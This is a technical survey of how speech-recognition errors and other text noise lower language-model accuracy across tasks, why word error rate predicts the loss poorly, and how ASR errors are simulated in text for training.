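Compressing the questions causes a large loss partly because it changes the meaning of some of them. A language model judged that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning, and on those the relative loss was 14.9%. For questions reworded conversationally, counting only those that kept their meaning made little difference, reducing the loss from 7.4% to 7.0%.

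The keyboard errors look mild partly because HIVE never alters numbers. Zhu and colleagues did alter them, and swapping letters or digits in 10% of words cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same arithmetic benchmark from 69.8% to 42.0%. The studies' results for fillers also differ. Zhu and colleagues found fillers almost harmless, but they placed them at natural pauses, while HIVE inserts one after about every fourth token, even in the middle of a phrase, as in "2 pads um, of paper".

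Fillers do not explain the cost of conversational wording, since removing them recovered nothing. Hu and colleagues examined twenty arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in written form but not in conversational form. None of the failures was a slip in arithmetic. In eleven, the model had lost a premise or attached it to the wrong thing. One problem states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and asks about two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model gave each disc its own limit:

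(1000 − 356) + (1000 − 135) = 1509

The conversational version ran the facts together in one long chain of clauses, and the model applied a single limit to both discs:

1000 − (356 + 135) = 509

In five other failures, the model worked out the right quantities but answered the wrong final question. Of the remaining four, one came from a confused chain of reasoning and three from rewrites that had changed the meaning. In a real transcript, a wrong word or missing sentence boundary could plausibly cause the same kind of misreading by changing how the neighbouring words fit together. However, removing capitals and punctuation from well-formed sentences lowered performance by only 2.7%, so the models relied more on sentence structure than on punctuation.

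Accuracy fell more when the model had to construct an answer than when it chose from a list. Averaged over all the alterations, the drop was 4.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on programming, but only 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. A list of options can help a model recover what the question was about. The contrast is smaller as a share of original accuracy, with losses of about 6% on GSM8K, 8% on programming and 3% on MMLU-Pro, because the models answered only 32.6% of the original MMLU-Pro questions correctly. On the other multiple-choice benchmark, TruthfulQA, conversational wording still lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

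### Lost tokens or lost information

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the loss of the question's original tokens. For each kind of alteration, they measured the share of those tokens that survived and the share of the altered question's tokens that were new. The surviving share correlated with the change in accuracy at r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The share of new tokens correlated at only −0.28. Compression left 52.1% of the original tokens in place, the lowest share of any alteration. In a separate test that changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

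The correlation is based on eighteen kinds of alteration. Those that removed the most tokens also reworded the question and sometimes changed its meaning, so the correlation cannot show that losing tokens causes the harm. Hu and colleagues also note exceptions. For example, moving the question to the front of an arithmetic problem left 95.7% of the tokens intact but lowered the score by 1.8 points.

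A better test changes the tokens without changing the text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this by splitting the same words into different, smaller tokens. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%. Both models were also in the HIVE experiment. On GSM8K, Qwen lost only 8.5 points when it read character by character, although hardly any of the usual tokens remained. HIVE's compressed questions kept half of their usual tokens, yet the five models' scores fell by 26.3 points on average.

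Unfamiliar tokens therefore do some harm, which varies by model, but lost or rearranged information seems to do more. The effect of longer reasoning also suggests this, since it helped one of HIVE's models overcome most typing errors but not compression. Light retraining did not remove the penalty for conversational wording without lowering accuracy on clean questions.

Like word error rate, token survival also counts a lost "the" as heavily as a lost name that determines the answer.

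### How far the homophone result can be trusted

Homophones barely reduced the models' performance in HIVE, but the test was mild. The program swapped at most three words per question and left number words alone, so it could not turn "four" into "for". On average, 99.0% of the original tokens remained. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect the mildness of the test as much as any robustness in the models.

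Other tests of homophones also show small average effects. When Zhu and colleagues put homophones into questions for Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems went from 95% to 93% or 94%, which is within chance variation. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* that homophones had limited impact on eleven models, while typing errors that produced nonsense strings consistently lowered accuracy. Their test was also mild, because it used only multiple-choice questions and some of the swapped words, such as two Japanese words for "answer", mean nearly the same thing.

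Many answers can also change even when the average change in accuracy is small. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy barely changed, but about fifty answers changed for each model, because new errors and lucky corrections roughly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the swaps. In HIVE, 7.5% of answers changed between right and wrong when a model received the same question twice. Tran's method compares the probabilities of fixed options, so it should be less prone to such noise, but measuring the noise would require a repeat run on unaltered questions.

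Random homophone swaps are also often easier to detect from context than real recognition errors. "Two pads of paper a weak", for example, is ungrammatical. A recogniser's errors tend to fit their surroundings better, and can affect several words in a row.

In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate the mistakes of Whisper's smallest version and used it to alter exam questions. All three language models tested became less accurate as the error rate rose. At similar word error rates, simulated image-reading errors did more harm than simulated speech recognition errors. The researchers attributed this to speech recognition errors leaving words whole. Whole words may therefore be easier for a model to process on average, even though a particular wrong word can be harder to detect.

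Jung and Choi's Korean test used actual Whisper transcripts of a synthetic voice with varying amounts of background noise. In 1,206 cases, the transcript differed from the reference text by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer in 53.4% of these cases, compared with 72.9% when given the correct text of the full set of questions. Part of the gap may be because the questions in the 1,206 cases were harder. A Korean character stands for a whole syllable and often has a meaning of its own, so one wrong character can do as much damage as a wrong word in English.

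## How much accuracy falls, by task and model

One wrong syllable can make a question unanswerable, as in Jung and Choi's Korean test, but models can still do some tasks when most words in the transcript are wrong. The difference depends largely on how often the recording repeats the information the task needs. Most studies of particular tasks use the output of real recognisers, unlike the HIVE experiment by Hu and colleagues.

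### Sorting news by topic

In *How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues (2007) trained simple classifiers to sort Reuters news reports into ten topics by the words they contain, then tested the classifiers on an IBM recogniser's transcripts of 200 reports. Accuracy fell only slightly, even though the transcripts had a WER of 66.7%.

According to one report, Sumitomo Bank would no longer be Japan's most profitable bank after its merger with the Heiwa Sogo Bank. The recogniser lost the name "Sumitomo" and turned "Heiwa Sogo Bank" into "high were so woman". The words "profitable bank", "merger" and "financial" survived, which is enough to suggest the topic but not to identify the merging banks. Words that identify a topic, such as "wheat" or "oil", also tend to recur, so a classifier can miss several and still be right.

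Misspellings did little harm either until they were everywhere. The better classifier was right on 86.2% of clean reports, 85.1% when 40% of the words were misspelt and 39.3% when all of them were. Training it on text with the same kind of misspelling in every word raised the last figure to 83.5%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. The classifier had learnt the most common misspellings of short words, such as "teh". This is early evidence that training on noisy text can work very well when the training noise closely matches the real noise, though the test used typing errors rather than speech recognition errors.

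### Six speakers at three noise levels

*ASR-GLUE* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested models on six tasks that depend more on exact wording. One was to judge whether a film review is positive. The other five involved comparing two sentences, for example to decide whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one statement follows from another.

Three men and three women from the United States read all the test sentences aloud. The researchers kept the quiet recordings and made two noisier versions by adding echo and sounds such as ringing phones and passing cars. Their recogniser, built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi, had a WER of 12.5% on the easiest set of quiet recordings and 47.0% on the hardest set of noisy ones. The researchers left out sentences with unusual names, abbreviations or addresses, which probably made the loss of accuracy smaller.

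BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, became less accurate on all six tasks, and its accuracy fell further as the noise increased. Three related models did the same on film reviews. Human annotators were much less affected, and two defences that Feng and colleagues tried did not fully close the gap. But the annotators listened to the audio, while BERT had only the transcript, so the comparison shows that the recordings still contained the answer but doesn't show whether a person could have found it in the transcripts.

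On the film reviews, the recogniser's most common mistake was to confuse words that sound alike, turning "Tommy dropped his ice cream" into "Tommy jumped his ice cream". BERT was most robust to errors where two words run together, as when "the drain is clogged" becomes "the drains clogged", perhaps because these errors often leave the main word recognisable. For every type of error, BERT's accuracy fell further as the noise increased.

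The speaker mattered as much as the noise. BERT was 27 to 32 percentage points more accurate on the reviews when one speaker read them than when another did. The first speaker's WER was 11.5% in quiet recordings and 26.0% in the loudest noise, while the second's was 38.4% even in quiet recordings.

### How much error a model tolerates

Shapira and colleagues looked for the error rate at which a model's performance clearly starts to fall. They had a synthetic voice read transcripts of meetings, court hearings and interviews, then added simulated room echo and five levels of office noise, which gave six sets of recordings including the clean audio. A small version of Whisper transcribed all six, and its word error rates reached about 90%.

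Four language models worked from these transcripts and from the reference texts. They wrote 281 meeting summaries, answered 2,083 questions with short extracts from hearings and interviews, and labelled 1,200 utterances by their role in the conversation, such as asking a yes-or-no question.

Shapira and colleagues define a model's noise-toleration point as the lowest WER at which its score is significantly below its score on reference texts. Let s(w) be the average score at a WER of w, and m(w) its 95% margin of error. The toleration point is the value w* for which

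s(w*) + m(w*) = s(0) − m(0)

At the toleration point, the highest plausible score on transcripts equals the lowest plausible score on reference texts. A model can lose accuracy well before this point without the test detecting it. A larger test set would have narrower margins, which would usually lower the toleration point for the same model.

| Task and scoring method | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
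|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, compared in pairs by a language model | 20% | 7% | 25% | 30% |
| Answers, with credit for near matches | 34% | 30% | 5% | 21% |
| Answers, exact matches only | 29% | 27% | 3% | 4% |
| Utterance labels, macro-F1 | 56% | 62% | 71% | 44% |

For summaries, the toleration points average a WER of about 20%, but the scoring method makes a large difference. On questions, GPT-4o-mini tolerated a WER of 21% when near matches earned credit, but only 4% when the answer had to match exactly. When the researchers scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written summary, two of the four models never showed a significant drop.

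A high toleration point can also mean that a model has little accuracy to lose. When answering questions, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini were clearly better than the other two models but had lower toleration points. Shapira and colleagues attribute the high toleration points for labelling utterances to the models being poor at that task in the first place.

The researchers then tested which errors matter most. They repaired only the errors that involved one type of word, such as nouns, and ran the models again. In one of their examples, the speaker says "as employers. The penny drops after a few weeks or months" and Whisper writes "as lawyers. The penny drops after the new songs". Repairing the nouns restores "employers", "weeks" and "months" but leaves the other mistakes. They scored each type of repair by

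effectiveness = relative gain in task score / √(reduction in WER)

and averaged this over the noise levels. The division rewards repairs that achieve a lot by changing few words.

| Words repaired (GPT-4o-mini) | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| All content words | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Nouns | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Function words | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Verbs | 0.07 | 0.09 |
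| Adverbs | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Repairing names helped most for all four models on questions and for three of the four on summaries. For Llama 3.1's summaries, repairing nouns helped most. For utterance labels, repairing function words such as "the" and "of" raised macro-F1 for every model, which makes sense because these words often show whether someone is asking or telling. But it also lowered accuracy, so this result is weak.

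The recordings used one synthetic voice, with no overlapping speakers. Real meetings have several speakers, who sometimes talk over each other, so they may produce a different mix of errors at the same WER.

### Questions that depend on one name or term

Jung and Choi also measured how accuracy on their 1,500 questions falls as noise increases while the passages stay correct. They used the character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words. The most accurate of their four models, EXAONE-3.5-32B, gave exactly the right answer to 78.2% of the original questions.

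| Character error rate in the question | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| 0% (original text) | 78.2% |
| 3.2% | 77.5% |
| 6.9% | 75.3% |
| 11.4% | 72.3% |
| 25.8% | 63.8% |
| 49.8% | 51.5% |

Accuracy falls only slightly until the noise becomes severe. The correct passage probably helps, because it limits the possible answers and supplies the right spelling of names. Jung and Choi also excluded questions that contained digits, which are easily corrupted and hard to guess.

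They compared a cascade with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes audio directly and is built on the same language model. The audio model gave exactly the right answer in 76.1% of cases on clean recordings and 55.5% in the worst noise, against 72.3% and 45.6% for the cascade. Not all of this lead comes from avoiding transcription errors, since the cascade's language model scored only 72.9% on the correct text. But the audio model also kept 73% of its clean score in the worst noise, while the cascade kept 63%. Billa found the opposite in English, where cascades held up better under background chatter, so neither design is reliably more robust.

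Errors in the question do more harm when the system must also find the documents that contain the answer. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested questions that need facts from several documents. Synthetic voices with American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents read 1,000 questions from each of three test sets. Whisper large-v3 transcribed them, a search program retrieved documents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Average WERs ranged from 5.2% to 17.1%. The Nigerian voice had the highest WER on every set and reduced F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, by 15% to 34% relative to correct text.

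Most of the new failures involved damaged names. One question was whether the director of *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or of another film was born earlier. Whisper transcribed the first title as "Honourable Peter Vijay", and a plain search then led to the wrong film. On the test set with the most names, 87% to 96% of newly failed questions contained a damaged name, compared with 54% to 82% on the other two. A simple program labelled the failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

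Bao concludes that more elaborate search methods amplify recognition errors. On one test set, the F1 of the most elaborate method, which links names in a graph and searches repeatedly, fell by 0.142 with the Nigerian voice, compared with 0.104 for a plain search. But the elaborate method started from a higher score, and as shares of their starting scores the losses were 19% and 17%. They were similarly close on the other two sets. The elaborate method also remained more accurate than the plain one with every accent, so its larger drop in F1 is not much of a reason to avoid it.

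Havare and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when people search for code by voice. The right piece of code was among the first five results for 92% of typed English questions, compared with 87% of questions read by a synthetic voice and transcribed by a recogniser. Among the first ten results, the share fell from 94% to 88%. Correct results also appeared lower in the list. Correcting the transcribed questions with a language model recovered part of the lost accuracy.

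These falls, which look modest, were measured only in English. Havare and colleagues also transcribed questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Bengali, where WERs were often around 50% and reached 73% for Bengali questions about the programming language PHP. They did not run the search test on these questions, so the loss for speakers of the four languages is unknown, but it is probably larger than in English.

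### Stronger models

A better language model does not necessarily lose less accuracy to recognition errors. In the worst noise, Jung and Choi's four models kept between 63% and 71% of the F1 they had on correct text, and the lowest-scoring model kept the largest share. Jung and Choi take this as a sign that the transcript, rather than the language model, limits accuracy.

The best evidence on leading models from 2026 shows a similar pattern. It comes from *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026), which describes a telephone agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme by asking them questions and filling in a form. Five women recorded scripted answers in good conditions, with background noise, and at different speeds and distances from the microphone. The researchers combined these recordings into 960 simulated calls. Eleven language models then extracted the answers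 from either the correct text or the transcripts of three commercial recognisers. The table gives the percentage of form fields that were correct at the end of the call for six of the models.

| Language model | Correct text | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.00 | 92.50 | 90.74 | 87.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95 | 89.37 | 89.97 | 84.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.56 | 58.66 | 90.92 | 86.09 |
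| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.41 | 92.03 | 92.22 | 85.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.99 | 91.50 | 88.82 | 86.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.83 | 91.84 | 90.39 | 83.37 |

The models differ more on correct text than on Nova-3's transcripts, where all eleven scored between 83% and 87%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the much newer GPT-5.5 on two of the three sets of transcripts. One would expect this if the missing fields could no longer be recovered from the text. For instance, a caller's district or telephone number can rarely be guessed from the rest of the conversation.

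GLM-5.1's score of 58.66% on the Scribe v2 transcripts needs another explanation. The transcripts contained the necessary information, since the other models did well on them, and GLM-5.1 coped with transcripts from the other two recognisers. A model can evidently fail on one recogniser's output for reasons that have little to do with its general ability.

The median drop in accuracy was 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points for single answers, depending on the recogniser, and 7.4 to 13.6 points for completed forms. Dalmia and colleagues attributed the difference to errors accumulating over the call.

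The researchers made the test harder by choosing names that are difficult to spell from their sound, but it was easier in that the women read clear, complete answers, without the self-corrections real callers make. There seem to be no comparable results for models released since, so it is not known whether the newest ones do better.

### Judging speakers and calls

Some systems use a transcript to assess the speaker. Loweimi and colleagues asked three language models to estimate the anxiety and depression of the 111 people in their lockdown recordings, each on a scale from 0 to 21. They compared the estimates with questionnaires the speakers had completed the same day. Each model worked from human transcripts and from those of the three Whisper versions, and made every estimate three times.

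The table compares human transcripts with those of the smallest Whisper version, which had a WER of 10.1%. The correlations show how well the models ranked people by their questionnaire scores, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Agreement shows how consistent the three estimates for each person were, and its maximum is also 1.

| Model and scale | Correlation, human transcripts | Correlation, Whisper | Agreement, human transcripts | Agreement, Whisper |
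|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, anxiety | 0.48 | 0.41 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.48 | 0.38 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anxiety | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The results for the third model, Phi-4, changed little. Its correlation for depression fell from 0.56 to 0.51, and its correlation for anxiety rose from 0.47 to 0.50. Loweimi and colleagues attribute the rise to Whisper removing many of the hesitations. Phi-4 had treated "erm" as a sign of anxiety, which it was not in these mostly older speakers. With only 111 speakers, a rise this small could also be chance.

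Llama's loss of consistency is more worrying than its lower correlations, because the model could give the same transcript noticeably different scores from one run to the next. The correlations hide some of this variation because the researchers averaged the three runs before calculating them, but a clinic that ran the model only once would have no averaging to reduce it.

Detecting scam calls seems easier. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary ones. With uncorrected transcripts, every model missed at most two scams and raised no false alarms. The average F1 was 0.992, compared with 0.995 after a fluent speaker had corrected the transcripts. A scammer usually gives many signs of fraud during a call, so a few wrong words may not matter. But the calls came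 from YouTube videos whose uploaders had already labelled the scams, and the scores are so close to perfect that the test could hardly show a loss of accuracy that might appear with harder calls.

There seem to be no published measurements of how much accuracy a content moderation classifier loses when it reads transcripts instead of correct text. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious speech, argues that transcription errors carry over into moderation, and gives the hypothetical example of "transfer 1000" becoming "transfer 100".

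### Which tasks tolerate errors

Recognition errors do the least harm in tasks where many words point to the same answer. Topic classification is the clearest example, and scam detection is probably another. Summaries of long meetings also remain fairly good at moderate error rates, though a good summary can still contain a wrong name. Errors do serious harm in tasks that depend on one particular name, number or technical term.

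*PARSA-Bench* (2026) found a similar division in Persian, using models that take audio directly. The more errors a model made transcribing a recording, the worse it did at translating the recording, answering questions about it or finding names in it. Transcription errors mattered much less for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge.

Recognition errors can reduce accuracy by different amounts even when two tasks both involve topics. Agarwal and colleagues' classifiers lost little accuracy at a WER of 66.7% because they only had to identify the topic of a whole report. *Reading Between the Waves* (2026) tested models that find where the topic changes in a video. At a WER of 38.1%, a text-only model lost 12.8 points of F1 on a scale of 100. It has to identify each boundary from a few nearby sentences, so it has fewer correct words to make up for the wrong ones. A model that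 also used the audio lost 5.8 points.

### Why average WER predicts the loss poorly

Average WER is a reasonable guide to how much accuracy falls when the task, the recogniser and the language model stay the same and only the difficulty of the audio changes. Jung and Choi's models became steadily less accurate as the noise increased. In Bao's study, WER and the losses had a correlation of 0.88 across accents, test sets and search methods.

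It is a much worse guide across different kinds of question. *SALMONN-duo* (2026) describes a voice agent in which one model talks to the user while another works out the answers from text. The table shows the second model's accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Question set | WER | Correct text | Transcripts | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaQ | 0.7% | 88.0% | 87.0% | −1.0 |
| WebQ | 2.9% | 80.8% | 76.7% | −4.1 |
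| TriviaQA | 3.3% | 93.2% | 91.3% | −1.9 |
| HotpotQA | 4.5% | 63.2% | 54.2% | −9.0 |
| HaluEval | 10.6% | 53.6% | 57.7% | +4.1 |

Accuracy fell most on HotpotQA, one of the sets that Bao used. Its questions require facts from several documents. Accuracy rose on the set with the highest WER, where a developer relying on WER would have expected the worst result, though the gain may be chance.

WER can also rank recognisers wrongly. In Dalmia and colleagues' Hindi test, Nova-3 had the lowest WER of five recognisers, at 82.6%, but its transcripts led to the largest losses in completed forms. The WERs were high because every difference in spelling or format counted as an error. The researchers then had a language model discard differences where the meaning was unchanged or the words merely sounded similar. This reduced the error rate to 10.4% for Nova-3 and 6.2% for Scribe v2, whose transcripts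 also led to the best forms. Pulikodan, Marathe and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, that the recogniser with fewer wrong words did not always lead to fewer wrong answers.

The main reason is that WER gives every word the same weight. When Shapira and colleagues corrected the content words in their worst transcripts, the WER fell from about 90% to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of these repaired transcripts were much better than its summaries of unrepaired transcripts with a similar WER. The errors left in the repaired transcripts were mostly in function words.

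Errors also fall unevenly across questions. With the Nigerian voice, Bao's most name-heavy test set had an average WER of 17.1%, but 41% of its questions had a WER of 20% or more. Recognition errors turned 25% to 38% of the answers to those questions from right to wrong, depending on the search method, but hardly any of the answers to questions with a WER below 5%.

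## Simulating recognition errors directly in text

To teach a downstream model to cope with recognition errors, developers need many transcripts that contain such errors, each paired with the right label or translation. Recordings for a particular task are often scarce, but correct text is usually plentiful, and an error simulator can make noisy copies of it. The simplest simulators work on words, without audio. They take little compute and require no change to the recogniser or the design of the downstream model. Four kinds are common, and they differ in how much they draw on the behaviour of a real recogniser. Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared several of them in *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors*. One of their example sentences, "The priest tied the knot", can show how each kind works.

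### Random replacement

The crudest simulator needs only a vocabulary and an error rate. The version that Wang and colleagues tested replaces words at random, at a rate equal to the recogniser's WER, and picks each replacement from the vocabulary with every word equally likely. At a rate of 28%, it changes one or two of the five words on average, and might produce "the priest tied parking knot".

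Beneš and Burget (2021), in *Text Augmentation for Language Models in High Error Recognition Scenario*, also simulate deletions and insertions. For each word, their program chooses at random, with unequal probabilities, whether to keep it, replace it, delete it or insert another. The resulting errors have roughly the right frequency but little else in common with a recogniser's, because the program ignores how words sound. It may replace "the" with "parking", for example.

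### Similar-sounding words

A second simulator allows only replacements that sound like the original word. Cui and colleagues' version looks up each word's phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary, which lists "tied" as T AY D. The candidates are all words within a small number of phoneme changes, such as "tide", which has the same phonemes, and "died", which differs in one. The program picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to how often it appears in a large collection of text. "The priest tied the knot" might become "the priest died the knot" or "the priest tied the not".

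Weighting by frequency can produce unrealistic errors. For "good", Cui and colleagues list "could", "goode", "would", "hood", "wood" and "should". Three of these are so common that they account for nearly 99% of the draws, so "a good meal" almost always becomes "a would meal", "a should meal" or "a could meal". A recogniser would rarely write any of these, because it takes into account which words tend to follow which.

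Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PiDA*, choose by closeness of sound instead. They work with Vietnamese, in which each written syllable is a separate unit. A neural network trained on phonemes turns each of about 9,400 syllables into a list of numbers, so that syllables with similar sounds have similar lists. The program replaces a syllable s with one of its five nearest neighbours, and the probability of choosing neighbour t is

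P(t | s) = exp(sim(s, t) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, u) / τ)

Here sim is the similarity of two syllables, the sum runs over the five neighbours u, and a lower τ favours the closest ones more strongly. At the chosen value of τ = 0.5, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.95 is only about 1.2 times as likely as one with a similarity of 0.85. The five neighbours are therefore almost equally likely, and most of the realism comes from limiting the choice to them.

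### A table of real confusions

A third simulator copies mistakes that a recogniser has made. Wang and colleagues use a method from 2007 that Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) extended in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*. The method requires transcripts with their reference texts, which can come from a different task.

A program aligns each transcript with its reference text by finding the smallest number of edits, as for WER. It then counts how often each word, or short run of words, in the reference texts lines up with each word or run in the transcripts. Correct recognitions count too. With invented numbers, part of the table might look like this:

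| Reference text | Transcripts, with counts |
|---|---|
| the priest | the priest (90), the priests (10) |
| tied | tied (80), tide (12), tired (8) |
| the knot | the knot (60), the not (30), not (10) |

To alter a new sentence, the program splits it at random into pieces that occur in the table, such as "the priest", "tied" and "the knot". It then picks a version of each piece at random, with probability proportional to its count. The result might be "the priest tide the not". With this split, the sentence stays unchanged 43% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), just as a recogniser gets some sentences entirely right.

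The alignment can put false confusions into the table. If a recogniser turns "move my appointment to" into "move appointment on to", one of the two shortest alignments pairs "appointment" with "on". The simulator may then write "on" for "appointment" in other sentences, although the recogniser never confused the two.

The table also has no entries for words missing from its source recordings. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues match such a word to the most similarly spelt one in the table. If "priest" were missing, the program might use the entry for "priests". To avoid introducing too many errors, the program does this only at a rate equal to the overall WER and leaves the word unchanged the rest of the time.

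When the new text resembles the source, the table reproduces the general pattern of errors well. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues tested this on requests to a film-information service on Amazon's Alexa. The simulated transcripts had a WER about 10% lower, in relative terms, than the real ones. Substitutions made up 53% of the simulated errors and 48% of the real ones, insertions 16% and 19%, and deletions 31% and 33%. A classifier trained to tell simulated from real transcripts was right only 60% of the time, or 65% after the researchers removed duplicates.

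### Reaching a chosen error rate

Developers often want a WER other than the one the table produces, for example to expose the model to several levels of noise. Setting every word to the same error rate would lose the distinction between easy and difficult words. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each word's rate by the rule

(1 − target word WER) / (1 − original word WER) = (1 − target overall WER) / (1 − original overall WER)

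The rule multiplies every word's chance of correct recognition by the same factor. Suppose the table gives an overall WER of 28% and the developer wants 15%. The factor is then 0.85/0.72, or about 1.18. The chance of recognizing "tied" correctly rises from 80% to 94.4%, while a harder word goes from 60% to 70.8% and remains harder. A 90% chance would rise above 100%, so Wang and colleagues cap the result just below 100%.

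In practice, the program changes only the count of correct recognitions. If T is the total count for a word, C the count of correct recognitions and H the desired chance of getting it right, the program adds

X = (H × T − C) / (1 − H)

For "tied", T is 100, C is 80 and H is 0.944, so X is 260. The new entry has 340 correct recognitions out of 360, which is 94.4%. A negative X raises the WER instead. The overall result is approximate because one entry, such as "the knot", can contain more than one word error.

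A table can only repeat errors already in it, but the simulator described in *Robust Unstructured Knowledge Access in Conversational Dialogue with ASR Errors* (2022) creates new ones by changing letters. It learns which letters tend to replace each other from a recogniser's candidate words for the same position, such as "deliver", "delver" and "lover". It then makes one to three random edits to a word, 90% of them replacements and 10% insertions. This is meant to keep the downstream model from learning a short, fixed list of errors. However, random letter changes can easily produce non-words, whereas most recognition errors are real words.

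### A language model that makes the errors

The confusion table uses almost no context, so it changes "tied" to "tide" as often in a sentence about a wedding as in one about the sea. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to choose a plausible error. One method in the survey by Peyghan and colleagues hides some words and uses BERT's guesses as the errors. These guesses fit the context, but BERT has no information about how the hidden word sounded.

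Cui and colleagues instead trained a language model on real recognition errors. They ran three public collections of English recordings through a commercial recogniser and discarded the transcripts that had no errors. This left about 930,000 pairs of correct and misrecognised sentences. They joined each pair into one text, with a marker between the two versions, and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 to predict it token by token. Given a new correct sentence and the marker, the model continues with a misrecognised version. Since the training pairs included no perfect transcripts, the model was unlikely to leave a sentence unchanged.

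If the generator always chose the most probable next token, it would produce the same version of a sentence every time. Cui and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which varies the output but excludes the least probable tokens. At each step, the program adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches at least 90%, then draws one of the tokens it has counted. For example, if the model gives "tied" a probability of 60% after "the priest", "told" 20%, "to" 12% and "down" 5%, the first three add up to 92%, so the program draws one of those three.

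Sampling sometimes produces text that has little to do with the original. To remove it, Cui and colleagues calculate

phone edit rate = phoneme edits between the two sentences / phonemes in the original

The original sentence has 15 phonemes. The table shows four versions from their generator. The last rate is calculated here from the phonemes they list.

| Generated sentence | Phoneme edits | Phone edit rate |
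|---|---|---|
| The priest tied the night | 1 | 0.07 |
| The priest told the knot | 2 | 0.13 |
| The priest down the knot | 3 | 0.20 |
| The priest to you, you | 7 | 0.47 |

For translation, they generated five versions of each sentence, discarded any with a rate above 1.0 and picked one of the rest at random. The limit is lenient, since even "The priest to you, you" passes easily. It still helped on one of the two German test sets, where removing it lowered the translation score from 20.2 to 18.6 and tightening it to 0.5 lowered the score to 19.7. On the other set, the limit made almost no difference.

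A large language model can make such errors without being trained to. *MEDSAGE* (Binici, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations between doctors and patients, for which recordings are scarce. The method counts how often a recogniser substitutes, inserts and deletes words, then marks random positions in the correct text at those rates, which gives the developer control over the WER. The prompt explains the marks and gives a few real examples, such as "took a Tylenol" becoming "shook tie-and-all". The language model then chooses the words for the substitutions and insertions, and the program makes the deletions.

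### Restaurant requests

Wang and colleagues tested the first and third of these methods, random replacement and the confusion table, on DSTC2, a public set of conversations with a restaurant-search system. A classifier built on BERT used 25 labels to describe what each caller was doing, such as asking for a phone number. The training set had 10,876 utterances and the test set 9,153. Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the sum of correct, wrong and missed labels.

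| Training text | Accuracy, transcripts | Accuracy, reference texts | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts only | 80.76% | 96.98% | – |
| With random replacement | 80.80% | 96.36% | 0.2% |
| With a confusion table, one copy | 80.98% | 96.95% | 1% |
| With a confusion table, three copies at different WERs | 81.05% | 97.19% | 2% |
| With a table counted on DSTC2's own transcripts | 82.90% | 96.87% | 13% |
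| With real transcripts | 83.03% | 96.88% | 14% |
| With real transcripts and three simulated copies | 83.19% | 96.80% | 15% |

Without DSTC2's own transcripts, the best simulation gained 0.29 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Part of the problem was that Wang and colleagues built their table by counting confusions in 10,000 utterances about films, tickets and restaurants, which contained only 43% of the distinct words in DSTC2 and 4% of its three-word sequences. When they built the table from DSTC2's own transcripts, the simulation did almost as well as adding those transcripts to the training data. They call this result an upper bound, because it assumes transcripts from exactly the right setting.

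Even training on real transcripts recovered only about a seventh of the lost accuracy. This fits the earlier error analysis, in which most mistakes came from transcripts that had lost the caller's meaning, since more realistic simulation would not restore the missing words.

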